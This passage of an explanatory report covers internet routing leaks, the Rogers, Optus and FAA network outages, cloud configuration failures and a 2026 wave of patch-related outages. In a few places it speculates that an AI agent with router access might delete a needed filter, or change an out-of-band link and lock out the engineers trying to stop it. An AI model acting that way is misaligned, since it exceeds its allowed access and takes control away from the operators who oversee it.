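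The two sides also disagreed about the "no export" tag, which marks a route that should not leave the network. Levy thought it would have limited the leak considerably. Noction replied that routers often lose the tag, and that it doesn't suit companies with several networks or customers who choose not to split blocks. When blocks aren't split, the optimizer's tagged route replaces the original, and the provider's own customers may lose access to tens of thousands of destinations.

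Hammett is probably right that other errors cause more leaks, but his argument leaves out how much damage each leak does. Snijders had already proposed a less risky design, in which the optimizer raises a real route's local preference, a ranking used only inside the network, instead of inventing routes for smaller address blocks. Noction confirmed that its product could also work this way. The operator then has to move traffic for a whole block at once, but any leaked route is at least real.

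### Origin validation and leak prevention in 2026

Many more networks now publish signed records. The number of records grew by 23 percent in 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and figures in Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) suggest that they covered roughly 60 percent of routes by early 2026. The records help only if other networks check them. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 percent did no origin validation and only 12.3 percent had full protection.

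Origin validation has had some success. In June 2026, an Indian carrier trying to block the messaging app Telegram sent false routes abroad, much as Pakistan Telecom had done. The network monitoring company Kentik (2026) credited validation with helping to limit the damage.

But it still misses invented routes if the signed record is too loose. In August 2026 an attacker announced a /24 inside a /16 belonging to Hetzner, a German hosting company. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, explains that the false route counted as valid because the attacker put Hetzner's number at the end of the path and Hetzner's record allowed any prefix length up to /24. The attacker used the route to send a malicious software update to some of a Hetzner customer's users. An optimizer's routes would also pass under such a record, since they keep the real origin.

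Leaks of real routes get past origin validation as well. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes one that Cloudflare itself caused that day. Its conventional automation software removed a list of addresses from a rule on a router in Miami. Without the list, the rule matched every internal IPv6 route, and the router announced routes learned from Meta and others to Cloudflare's providers. The leak lasted 25 minutes, until an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation.

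RFC 9234, *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, is a newer standard that addresses this kind of leak. Neighboring networks declare which is the customer and which is the provider, and their routers put an "only to customer" mark on routes that must not go back up to a provider. If the networks had used it in 2019, DQE's router would have marked the routes it sent to Allegheny. Allegheny's router would not have sent them on to Verizon, and if it had, Verizon's could have rejected them.

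Few networks use it so far. *BGP Role model*, by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, reports that 67 networks set the mark on routes that Cloudflare received from its thousands of neighbors over three months. As of August 2026, Juniper's routers supported the standard, Cisco had announced support for one of its systems, and Nokia, Arista and Huawei did not support it. In a test, about a third of the IPv4 paths lost the mark, mostly through two large providers, Arelion and GTT. Both had been removing unfamiliar data from routes as a precaution after earlier incidents. Arelion has since stopped, but GTT has not.

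An incident in May 2025 gives some reason for that caution. One network sent out a route with a corrupted data field. Servillo and colleagues report that Juniper routers passed it along and Arista routers reset their connections. More than 150,000 routing updates followed within ten seconds.

Even with full adoption, RFC 9234 would not stop a network from announcing someone else's addresses as its own, as Pakistan Telecom did. Nor would it have stopped DQE from sending invented routes to its customers, because the standard lets providers send customers any route. A related method, ASPA, uses signed lists of each network's providers to detect implausible paths. APNIC found such lists for only about 0.5 percent of networks in early 2026, and the procedure for checking them was still a draft that August.

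Neither origin validation nor RFC 9234 limits how finely a network may split its own addresses. In IPv6, a network could announce a single /29 block as 524,288 separate /48 routes, more than twice the total of about 219,000 in the whole IPv6 routing table. Operators can cap the number of routes they accept, but they set the caps loosely to leave room for growth.

### What a learning optimizer would change

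Noction said it always sends out test routes when it installs its optimizer, to check that they stay inside the customer's network. Such a test covers only the connections that exist that day, and if Snijders guessed correctly about Allegheny, the link to Verizon was new. An optimizer that kept learning in service might also start splitting blocks it had left whole during the test, and engineers would find it harder to predict which ones.

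An AI agent with access to router settings could also change the filters, for example by deleting one it wrongly judged to be unused. A filter on DQE's own routers would then offer little protection.

An automated system running a customer's network could not change Verizon's filters, which would work equally well whether a person, a script or an AI agent had produced the routes. A limit on the number of routes would be the weakest filter, because routes to a few dozen address blocks belonging to popular services could divert a great deal of traffic without exceeding it. A registry filter would reject even one route from a network not on the customer's list.

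## Rogers, Optus and the US air traffic network: telecom failures that stopped other services

The filters missing in 2019 should have been at the borders between networks. Operators also need filters inside a network, and deleting one can do more damage than a route leak. On July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, deleted one of these internal filters, and more than 12 million customers lost their mobile, internet and home phone service. In November 2023, the Australian operator Optus lost its whole network when about 90 routers disconnected themselves to avoid an overload. In November 2026, a flood of messages on the US air traffic control network stopped departures across the country.

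Nobody has traced any of the three failures to AI. The equipment was conventional, and each failure began during routine upgrade work. But the outages stopped emergency calls, card payments, trains and flights, and those at Rogers and Optus are unusually well documented.

### The filter that Rogers deleted

Rogers carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic over one set of central routers, called the core. Distribution routers collected traffic from customers and passed it to the core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecom regulator, traces the outage to a mistake in the distribution routers' settings.

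These routers learned routes to the rest of the internet through BGP and shared routes within Rogers through another protocol, OSPF (Open Shortest Path First). With OSPF, each router keeps a map of the network and recalculates its paths whenever the map changes. This works well for the limited number of routes inside one company, but the full BGP table has hundreds of thousands. The filter controlled which BGP routes could enter OSPF.

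The failure took only a few minutes:

1. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, staff deleted the filter while tidying up the distribution routers' settings.
2. The routers fell back on their standard settings, which let internet routes into OSPF, and sent the core routers the full BGP table.
3. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power. They began failing within two minutes.
4. Without the core, traffic had no way across the network, and every Rogers service in Canada stopped.

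Rogers had not limited how many routes its core routers would accept, or how many BGP routes its distribution routers could pass into OSPF. The first limit could have prevented the outage. Xona Partners judged the network's overall design reliable and typical of a large operator. Rogers had spare equipment and had divided its network into regions, but neither helped much against a flood of routes that reached the whole core. Mobile and fixed-line service shared that core, a common way to save money, so customers lost both.

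### A risk score that fell with each success

The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase as high risk. Its risk-scoring algorithm then took earlier successes into account, so later phases received a medium rating and the sixth a low one. The low rating meant the change did not need extra scrutiny, approval from senior staff or a laboratory test.

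Earlier successes are good evidence about the next change only if both could fail in the same way. The earlier phases had gone well with the filter in place, so their success could not show what would happen without it.

Xona Partners considers any change to how BGP routes are passed into OSPF high risk, whatever came before it. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm, and the new one would have rated this change high risk. Xona cautioned that the new algorithm is complex and that only practice will show how well it works.

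They do not describe either version as AI. But an operator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by giving it more freedom after each successful task. A hundred correct changes to cell borders would be little evidence that the agent can safely edit a route filter.

### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers's engineers needed the error logs from the failed routers, but the network they used to manage equipment ran over the same core. The operations center had no backup connection from another company. Most staff also had Rogers phones, so the company struggled to gather the people it needed, and staff took more than two hours to reach the operations center. About five hours into the outage, Rogers began sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites so that employees there could communicate.

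The engineers also concentrated at first on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the team suspected two and reversed the wrong one first. At 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer warned the rival operators Bell and Telus about a possible cyberattack. The team took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

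Rogers then restored the network region by region. If millions of phones had tried to register at once, they could have overloaded the mobile core, and the phones that failed would have tried again. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021, so it limited how quickly phones could rejoin. The restoration lasted until 7:00 a.m. on July 9, about 26 hours after the deletion.

### The safety limit that shut down Optus

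Optus did have limits on its routers. *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, begins its timeline at 4:05 a.m. on November 8, 2023, when Singtel, Optus's Singaporean owner, was carrying out a routine software upgrade on an international exchange that supplied Optus with routes. With one link out of service, traffic and routes shifted to another that was configured differently. Many more routes than usual then spread through Optus's network.

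About 90 Optus routers reached a preset limit and disconnected from the core to protect themselves. iTnews' *Outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes Optus as saying the limits were default settings. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive, told the Senate committee that the network team had not known about this safeguard. In its risk reviews, the company had never considered that all 90 routers might disconnect at once.

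Each router disconnected to protect itself, and together these disconnections caused an outage for an estimated 10.2 million customers. The limit on routes had become a common-mode fault because the flood of routes that disconnected one router also disconnected its backups.

The companies disagreed about the cause. Optus first pointed to the routing changes from outside its network, and Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause. Optus then described the upgrade as the trigger and its own router settings as the root cause. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured. Optus's second explanation is more convincing, because upgrades routinely take links down and a large network has to cope with that.

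Rogers's routers crashed because nothing limited the number of routes they accepted. Optus's routers had a limit and disconnected themselves when they reached it. A router's response at its limit is important, because it can raise an alarm, ignore further routes, close the connection that is sending too many, or cut itself off completely. In the 2019 leak, a limit at Verizon would have closed one customer's connection. A similar limit where the extra routes entered Optus's network might have closed only one international link, if it had been stricter than the limits on the 90 routers.

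Optus started rebooting equipment at 10:30 a.m., more than six hours after the failure. Its engineers had to restart around 100 devices at 14 sites. Over half of the network's sites were working by noon, and 99 percent of customers had service by 4 p.m.

Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021, also involved a safeguard that acted everywhere at once. According to the company's postmortem, a maintenance command disconnected the links between its data centers, and a bug in a checking tool let the command through. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into internet addresses, were at smaller sites around the world. Each site was designed to withdraw its BGP routes if it could not reach the data centers, so that users would go to a site that could. That day every site lost contact and withdrew its routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them,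 so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. The withdrawal followed a fixed rule and involved no AI.

### Out-of-band management

Out-of-band management lets engineers reach equipment over a separate connection when the main network is down. Typically, a device called a console server plugs into a maintenance port on each router and connects to the operations center through another company's line or mobile network. An engineer can then read the router's error messages and undo a change without traveling to the site, even if the router has lost all its routes.

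A second connection is of little use if it has a hidden dependence on the first. For example, engineers may still be locked out if the system that checks their passwords runs on the main network. Facebook had an out-of-band network, but it was also down during the outage, so the company had to send engineers to its data centers. Operators can find such dependencies by running drills with the main network cut off. Rogers ran drills before 2022, but they did not reveal that its operations center lacked a backup connection.

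After its outage, Rogers built a separate management network with its own routers and installed lines from other providers at important sites. Xona Partners recommended adding satellite links. After the Optus outage, Australia's government tightened several legal duties and accepted a recommendation that operators be able to reach their management tools remotely when the core network fails.

Automatic rollback can help even when engineers have no access, because a router with this feature returns to its previous settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a set time. Rogers had not switched it on. The consultants were unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers, possibly because an engineer could have confirmed the deletion before noticing that the core was failing.

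### Emergency calls on a half-working network

A mobile phone that cannot detect its own network can usually make an emergency call through a competitor's. During the Rogers outage, many phones did not switch because Rogers' towers were still transmitting even though its core network had failed. The phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete their calls.

Some 911 calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly came back, and some newer phones looked for another network on their own. The public version of the assessment omits how many calls failed. Customers could have forced their phones onto another network by removing the SIM card, but Rogers did not tell them this. Rogers also took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 network.

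Emergency alerts did not reach Rogers's mobile customers either. Pelmorex, the company that distributes alerts across Canada, contacted Rogers after seeing news reports of the outage. That morning, Pelmorex sent out an alert from Langham, Saskatchewan, which Rogers received but could not deliver to phones.

Optus's newer towers handled this better. When the core failed, the 4G and 5G towers automatically switched off their signals, which freed phones to look for another operator. But some 3G towers stayed on, and a government review concluded that phones near them had probably kept trying to use Optus. The company first reported 229 failed emergency calls, then corrected the figure two months later to at least 2,697.

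Automatic shutdown was therefore helpful for the towers, because other operators' networks could take over their work, but disastrous for the routers, which had all disconnected together and left no alternative. Before taking a machine out of service, software should check that something else can do its work and isn't about to shut down for the same reason.

Roaming also has limits when an outage is this large. Canada's main operators have since agreed to carry one another's customers in an emergency. But Rogers had more than 10 million mobile subscribers, and Xona Partners doubted it was possible to know whether the other networks would have had the capacity for them.

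### Payments, trains and hospitals

The Rogers outage also interrupted Interac, the company behind Canada's debit payments and e-Transfer service. Rogers noted that many of its critical customers have backup connections, but a payment can also fail if the shop's card terminal loses its connection. In Australia, Optus told the senators that about half of the affected payment terminals could not switch to another provider. The Optus outage affected an estimated 400,000 small businesses, some of which lost a whole day's trade.

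Some of the other effects continued after the connection was restored. In Melbourne, train drivers could not talk to the control center, so the operator stopped all trains for about an hour in the early morning. Drivers and trains were then in the wrong places, which is probably why the operator had to cancel hundreds of trains over the rest of the day.

The Australian Parliament's inquiry also heard of phone problems at 70 hospitals and clinics owned by one private company. Problems at the Royal Adelaide Hospital left the hospital in Broken Hill, a remote town in another state, unable to refer patients to its usual retrieval center. A telecom outage at one hospital can therefore disrupt another hospital whose own phones work.

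### The FAA ground stop of November 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on a private network, run by the defense contractor L3Harris, to connect radars, radio stations and control centers. CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure* explains that the network is separate from the public internet and mixes old equipment with new. Much of the old equipment uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed, repeating time slot on a shared line.

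On the afternoon of Friday, November 13, 2026, controllers at the Indianapolis center and the pilots they were guiding began hearing static and interruptions. *The Single Router in Southern Arkansas* (Tangel and FitzGerald, 2026) reports that FAA staff first searched in Indianapolis before finding the source elsewhere. As at Rogers, the first symptoms appeared some distance from the fault.

The source was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the agency's findings that the attempts disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic, and that instability spread to several facilities that handle planes near airports. The excess network traffic came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been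 installing a new router. The network became stable once L3Harris blocked both sites, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., more than four hours after the FAA halted them.

A modern web server can easily handle 250 connection attempts a second, so that rate alone does not explain the damage. The broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices instead of one, may have multiplied the traffic. To fix the problem, the FAA disabled this function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. If each attempt went to hundreds of devices, the network would have had to deliver tens of thousands of messages a second, some of them to equipment decades old. L3Harris has not explained why the flood spread across the country (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

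About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Some radars and radio frequencies kept working throughout. Operators canceled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

### The dispute over the root cause

On December 1, FAA chief Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" of the router in El Dorado. Bedford said a fault in the main fiber line had kept the router from configuring itself properly (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). He also testified that the technician had "forced it through", which started the flood on a backup copper line (quoted in Inquisitr, *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop*, 2026). A first attempt to install the router on October 21 had failed.

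The evening before the hearing, L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of routers, made worse by the recent replacement of a copper line with fiber. The company said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. HPE, which owns the maker of the new device, replied that nobody had asked it for one and that the device had worked as configured. HPE also said the device was a bridge between old and new kinds of connection, not a router, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented.

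These explanations can all be partly true. A bad installation may have started the flood, and an incompatibility may have allowed it to grow. Bedford also spoke of a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements coincided. A statement that equipment "worked as configured" doesn't settle much, since the same was true of Optus's Cisco routers.

L3Harris and the government also have interests to protect. L3Harris has a contract worth up to $3.5 billion to upgrade the network, and the government wants $50 billion from Congress to replace a system it calls outdated. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

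Officials stressed that L3Harris had installed at least 68 similar devices without trouble, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each installation had a 1% chance of failing, 68 in a row would still succeed about half the time. The earlier successes may also have revealed little about this installation because the line, unlike a typical one, had a faulty fiber connection, just as the early phases of Rogers's upgrade revealed little about the filter.

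The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. Neither the agency nor L3Harris has attributed the outage to AI, though there was a wider debate about AI's part in that month's outages.

### What made the outages long or short

| | Rogers, 2022 | Optus, 2023 | FAA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff deleted a route filter | An upgrade elsewhere sent extra routes into the network | A faulty router installation, according to preliminary findings |
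| Spread | A flood of routes crashed the core routers | About 90 routers reached the same kind of limit and disconnected | A flood of connection attempts destabilized old equipment |
| Recovery | Engineers found the cause after 14 hours and restored service by region | Engineers rebooted about 100 devices at 14 sites | L3Harris blocked two sites |
| Duration | About 26 hours | About 12 hours | More than 4 hours |
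| Main harm elsewhere | Emergency calls, public alerts, payments | Emergency calls, payments, trains, hospitals | Thousands of canceled flights |

At both Rogers and Optus, more than half of the outage had passed before engineers began the repair that worked. The FAA's network was still partly working, which probably made the source easier to find, and L3Harris could stop the flood by isolating two sites. The FAA could also make its whole system fairly safe by keeping planes on the ground, while a telecom operator has no equivalent way to protect someone who needs an ambulance.

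Rogers has been working on a separate core for its mobile network, so that one failure would no longer stop both mobile and fixed-line service. Xona Partners pointed out that this assumes Rogers will not make the same harmful change to both cores at the same time. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (July 2024) accepted that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage.

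Rogers has also automated more of its change process to reduce manual errors. The consultants supported this but advised the company to keep auditing the tools, in case an automation error or poor data caused the next outage.

The long searches for a cause are a reasonable argument for using AI agents in network operations, because an agent could compare thousands of log entries with the night's changes much faster than an engineer. But at Rogers, engineers couldn't reach the logs, and an agent that depended on the same core would have been cut off too. It would need its own out-of-band connection. If it could also change that connection's settings, one mistake could lock out the engineers trying to stop it.

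## Google Cloud, Cloudflare and the 2026 patch rush: faulty changes applied everywhere at once

In the telecom outages, a change in one place set off a flood that overwhelmed equipment elsewhere. Cloud companies can break a network more directly, because their software copies settings to servers around the world within seconds. If a setting is wrong, every server may have it before anyone notices the problem. Google Cloud failed this way in June 2025 and Cloudflare in November 2025. Both used staged rollout, applying a change to a small part of a system first and widening it only if nothing broke, but the fault reached the servers in data that skipped the stages.

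In November 2026, several banks, an airline and a US intelligence agency had outages within days of each other, although they shared no system that could have spread an error between them. Officials blamed a rush to fix security flaws that AI had found.

### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Before Google's cloud carries out a request from a customer's program, software called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its usage quota. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own database, so a failure in one region should leave the others working. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies the rules to every regional database almost instantly.

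Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a customer whose checkout and payments were failing at the time, reproduces Google's incident report. On May 29, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code would run only after someone added a rule of the new kind, and nobody did so during the rollout, so nothing broke. But if a field in such a rule was blank, Service Control would crash instead of reporting an error.

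At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a rule with blank fields entered the databases, and copies reached every region within seconds. Service Control ran the new code for the first time and crashed, then restarted, read the same rule and crashed again. The staged rollout had tested the code only while it was unused, much as the early phases of Rogers's upgrade had never tested the network without its filter. Google concluded that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few internal projects first, would have exposed the flaw.

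Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, and they had turned it off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first, but us-central1, one of the larger ones, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

That region was slow because its many copies of Service Control restarted together and all requested their rules from the same database, which overloaded it. The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and doubles the range of possible waits after each failure. If 6,000 programs restart at once and all contact the database within one second, spreading those requests randomly over a minute reduces the rate from 6,000 a second to about 100. If that is still too many, a two-minute range halves the rate. Service Control lacked this feature,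 so engineers had to limit the restarts themselves and send some of the traffic to other databases.

The outage spread to companies that build on Google's cloud. GitLab's software-development service was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Google's public status page had also failed, so Google did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers received no alarm because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud.

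Google promised to roll out even worldwide settings gradually, with time to check them. It also planned to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks stops working. That is reasonable for a quota check, where the worst result is some excess use, but letting everyone in when a permission check stops working would be a security hole.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Websites use Cloudflare partly to tell human visitors from bots. A machine-learning model scores each request using about 60 traits, which Cloudflare calls features. Cloudflare lists these features in a file that its traffic servers read. Bot operators keep changing their tactics, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

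Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that builds the file looked up a table's columns without specifying which database to look in. The change gave it access to a second, underlying set of tables, so its list filled up with duplicates.

The traffic servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, more than three times what they needed. The new file exceeded that limit. The servers' software had no instructions for handling this, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, confirmed from outside that the connections still worked and the errors came from the servers.

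Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked likely bots then turned away real people. Wrong scores can be harder to notice than a crash, so a network controller that keeps running on bad inputs could do damage for longer than one that stops.

The faults were in ordinary code around the model, which never received a usable list of inputs. A trained controller in a telecom network would also need fresh inputs, and if every copy receives them from one source, a bad file could disable all the copies at once.

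### Why the failures came and went

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across a cluster of database machines. Every five minutes, the program that built the file ran on some part of that cluster. The whole network received a bad file if that part already had the change, and a good one otherwise. Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again until every machine had the change and every file was bad.

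Internal errors rarely behave like this, so engineers initially suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers thought the attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems.

Alternating between good and bad files also makes it harder to troubleshoot by changing something and seeing whether the problem stops, because a useless repair could easily appear to work. If half of the database machines had the new permissions, a failure would have a 50 percent chance of ending at the next rebuild, whatever the engineers did, and a 25 percent chance of not recurring for two rebuilds in a row.

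Staged rollout normally helps engineers find a fault, because only the machines with the change fail. Here the changed machines were databases that worked correctly, while the failures appeared on traffic servers that nobody had changed.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team spent about an hour and a half working on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the traffic servers. At 14:24 they stopped the new files, and by 14:30 a good file had reached the whole network. A backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, then overloaded the customer dashboard for almost an hour. Everything was working again at 17:06.

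Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from customers. Counting a file's features before release takes a fraction of a second, so it would barely delay the response to new bots. Servers could also keep using their last working file when a new one fails the check.

### CrowdStrike, a second Cloudflare outage and Microsoft

A file from the security company CrowdStrike caused a larger outage on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike released new versions of its Windows software in stages, and customers could delay installing them, but it sent files describing new attack methods to everyone at once. The July 19 file made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.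 Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

Cloudflare failed again on December 5, 2025, for about 25 minutes, while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers were gradually increasing the amount of data that its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so they switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug that affected customers who account for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The company had started making such updates safer after the November outage but had not finished.

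A maintenance tool at Microsoft caused an outage in 2026 by removing too many network routes. Operators often remove routes to steer traffic away from equipment that needs work, so a command to remove them may not look suspicious. A cap on how many routes the tool can remove at once would limit the damage.

### November 2026: a shared deadline instead of a shared system

The outages of November 2026 began with Microsoft's email service on Thursday, November 12, and the US air traffic network the next day. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble the following Monday. By Tuesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had lost its classified network. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Apple also had outages.

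The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. It cited three unnamed people familiar with the private conversations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*.

A patch rush can lead unconnected organizations to change their systems at the same time. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. Every customer then has a reason to install the patch within the same few days. Organizations may be installing different patches on different systems, but the shared deadline makes them all more likely to make a mistake that week. This differs from a synchronized policy error in the strict sense, in which one wrong setting reaches everyone.

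Hurried patching matters to anyone who relies on a second provider as a backup, because it can make both providers more likely to fail in the same week. Suppose two banks each have a 1 percent chance of an outage in a normal week, and their outages are independent. Both would fail in the same week about once in 10,000 weeks. If hurried patching raises each bank's chance to 5 percent, both would fail in about one such week in 400. A fivefold rise in each bank's risk therefore makes losing both 25 times as likely.

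The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. By mid-November, Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026) notes in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 employees, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

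Even a small risk per fix adds up. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, 170 fixes would carry a 16 percent chance of at least one, and 1,400 would carry a 75 percent chance. The real increase is probably smaller, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update and no company uses all of its products.

### What officials and companies said

Several US officials supported the patching explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, pointed to patching on a "much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Clayton also told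 a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. The outages could be unrelated and still result from patching, because organizations under the same pressure can make separate mistakes.

The officials offered little technical detail. Warner called his own assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that his statement named no affected system and established no common cause. The officials may also have relied on the same briefings, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Banks and agencies also have some reason to blame hurried security fixes, which sound more responsible than ordinary carelessness.

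The organizations' own explanations were mixed:

| Organization | Stated cause | Could a hurried patch have played a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Two software bugs, more traffic and reduced server capacity | Possibly, but one of the bugs was months old |
| FAA | A flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment | Unlikely, since the flood came from a router installation |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks | Yes, if a recent patch introduced the bug |
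| United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem | Unknown |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Possibly, since maintenance often includes patching |

Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the Sun's central claim misleading and the idea of a new systemic risk from AI-driven patching unproven. It also concluded that the official explanations contradicted the newspaper's account. That conclusion is too strong for JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, whose explanations do not rule out a patch as the cause. But "unproven" is fair, because no organization has published a postmortem tracing its outage to a particular hurried fix, the way Google and Cloudflare traced theirs to faulty data.

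The timing is also weak evidence. Microsoft normally releases its monthly fixes on the second Tuesday, which was November 10, two days before the first outage. But about one day in four falls in the week after a release, so a group of unrelated outages could easily have begun then.

### Were there more outages than usual?

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending November 16. Walker (2026) noted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that this was the highest weekly total in a year. But Downdetector recorded only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

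The weekly total mostly reflects how many people noticed a problem. Microsoft's email service alone has about 450 million users, so one long outage could account for many of the reports. The 30-day figure is a better guide to how often services failed, but it fits poorly with the patching explanation because Microsoft's record update came out in October.

Three outages instead of five could still be chance. If major outages occur at random and average five a month, about one month in four will have three or fewer. If patching had doubled the average to ten, only about one month in a hundred would have so few. A doubling is therefore unlikely, but a modest increase is possible. The count would also exclude failures the public never sees, such as one on a classified network.

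Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had very little in common. She described them as cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and said AI-written code had nothing to do with them. She compared this kind of failure to a broken traffic light that causes gridlock in the surrounding streets. Her comparison explains how a failure spreads but not what starts it, which could be a faulty patch.

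Security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that people see patterns everywhere and tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. The Downdetector figures support his warning, since the month in which people were discussing a wave of outages had fewer major ones than usual.

David Woods, a professor emeritus at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, was more worried. He argued that companies are removing tests, cross-checks and other safeguards to make systems faster and cheaper. If he is right, the patch rush only added to an existing danger. His argument fits the failures at Google and Cloudflare, where a simple check would have stopped the bad data, but it does not explain what went wrong at the banks.

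Public debate often confused different claims about AI's role in the outages. Tangermann (2026) blamed AI for them in the headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but described organizations installing updates to defend against AI-assisted attacks. AI clearly increased the number of flaws that companies had to fix. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code might also be contributing, but nobody has tied AI-written code to a particular outage that week. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent caused one by its own actions.

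### Patching fast or testing in stages

Suppose a company has 10,000 servers and a patch for a serious flaw. It installs the patch on 1 percent of the servers on the first day, 10 percent by the second and all of them by the third. If the patch is faulty and the fault appears within a day, 100 servers fail instead of 10,000. But attackers can find 9,900 unprotected servers on the first day and 9,000 on the second.

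An attacker may need only one way in, so patching the first 1,000 servers hardly improves the company's security. Staging therefore reduces the damage from a bad patch right away, but leaves the company exposed to attack for almost two days. Whether that tradeoff is worth accepting depends on how likely and how harmful each outcome is.

Suppose the patch has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that a staged rollout would reveal, and an outage on all servers would cost $20 million. Staging then saves about $200,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in during the delay is 0.1 percent and a break-in would cost $100 million, the delay costs $100,000 on average, so staging is the better choice. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 2 percent, the delay costs $2 million on average, and the company should patch immediately.

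Most flaws are not that urgent. Of about 100,000 disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 percent, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. A company that rushes to patch every flaw takes the risks of hurried patching about 73 times for each flaw that attackers are known to have used. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, some attacks go undetected, and quick patching may be one reason the figure is so low.

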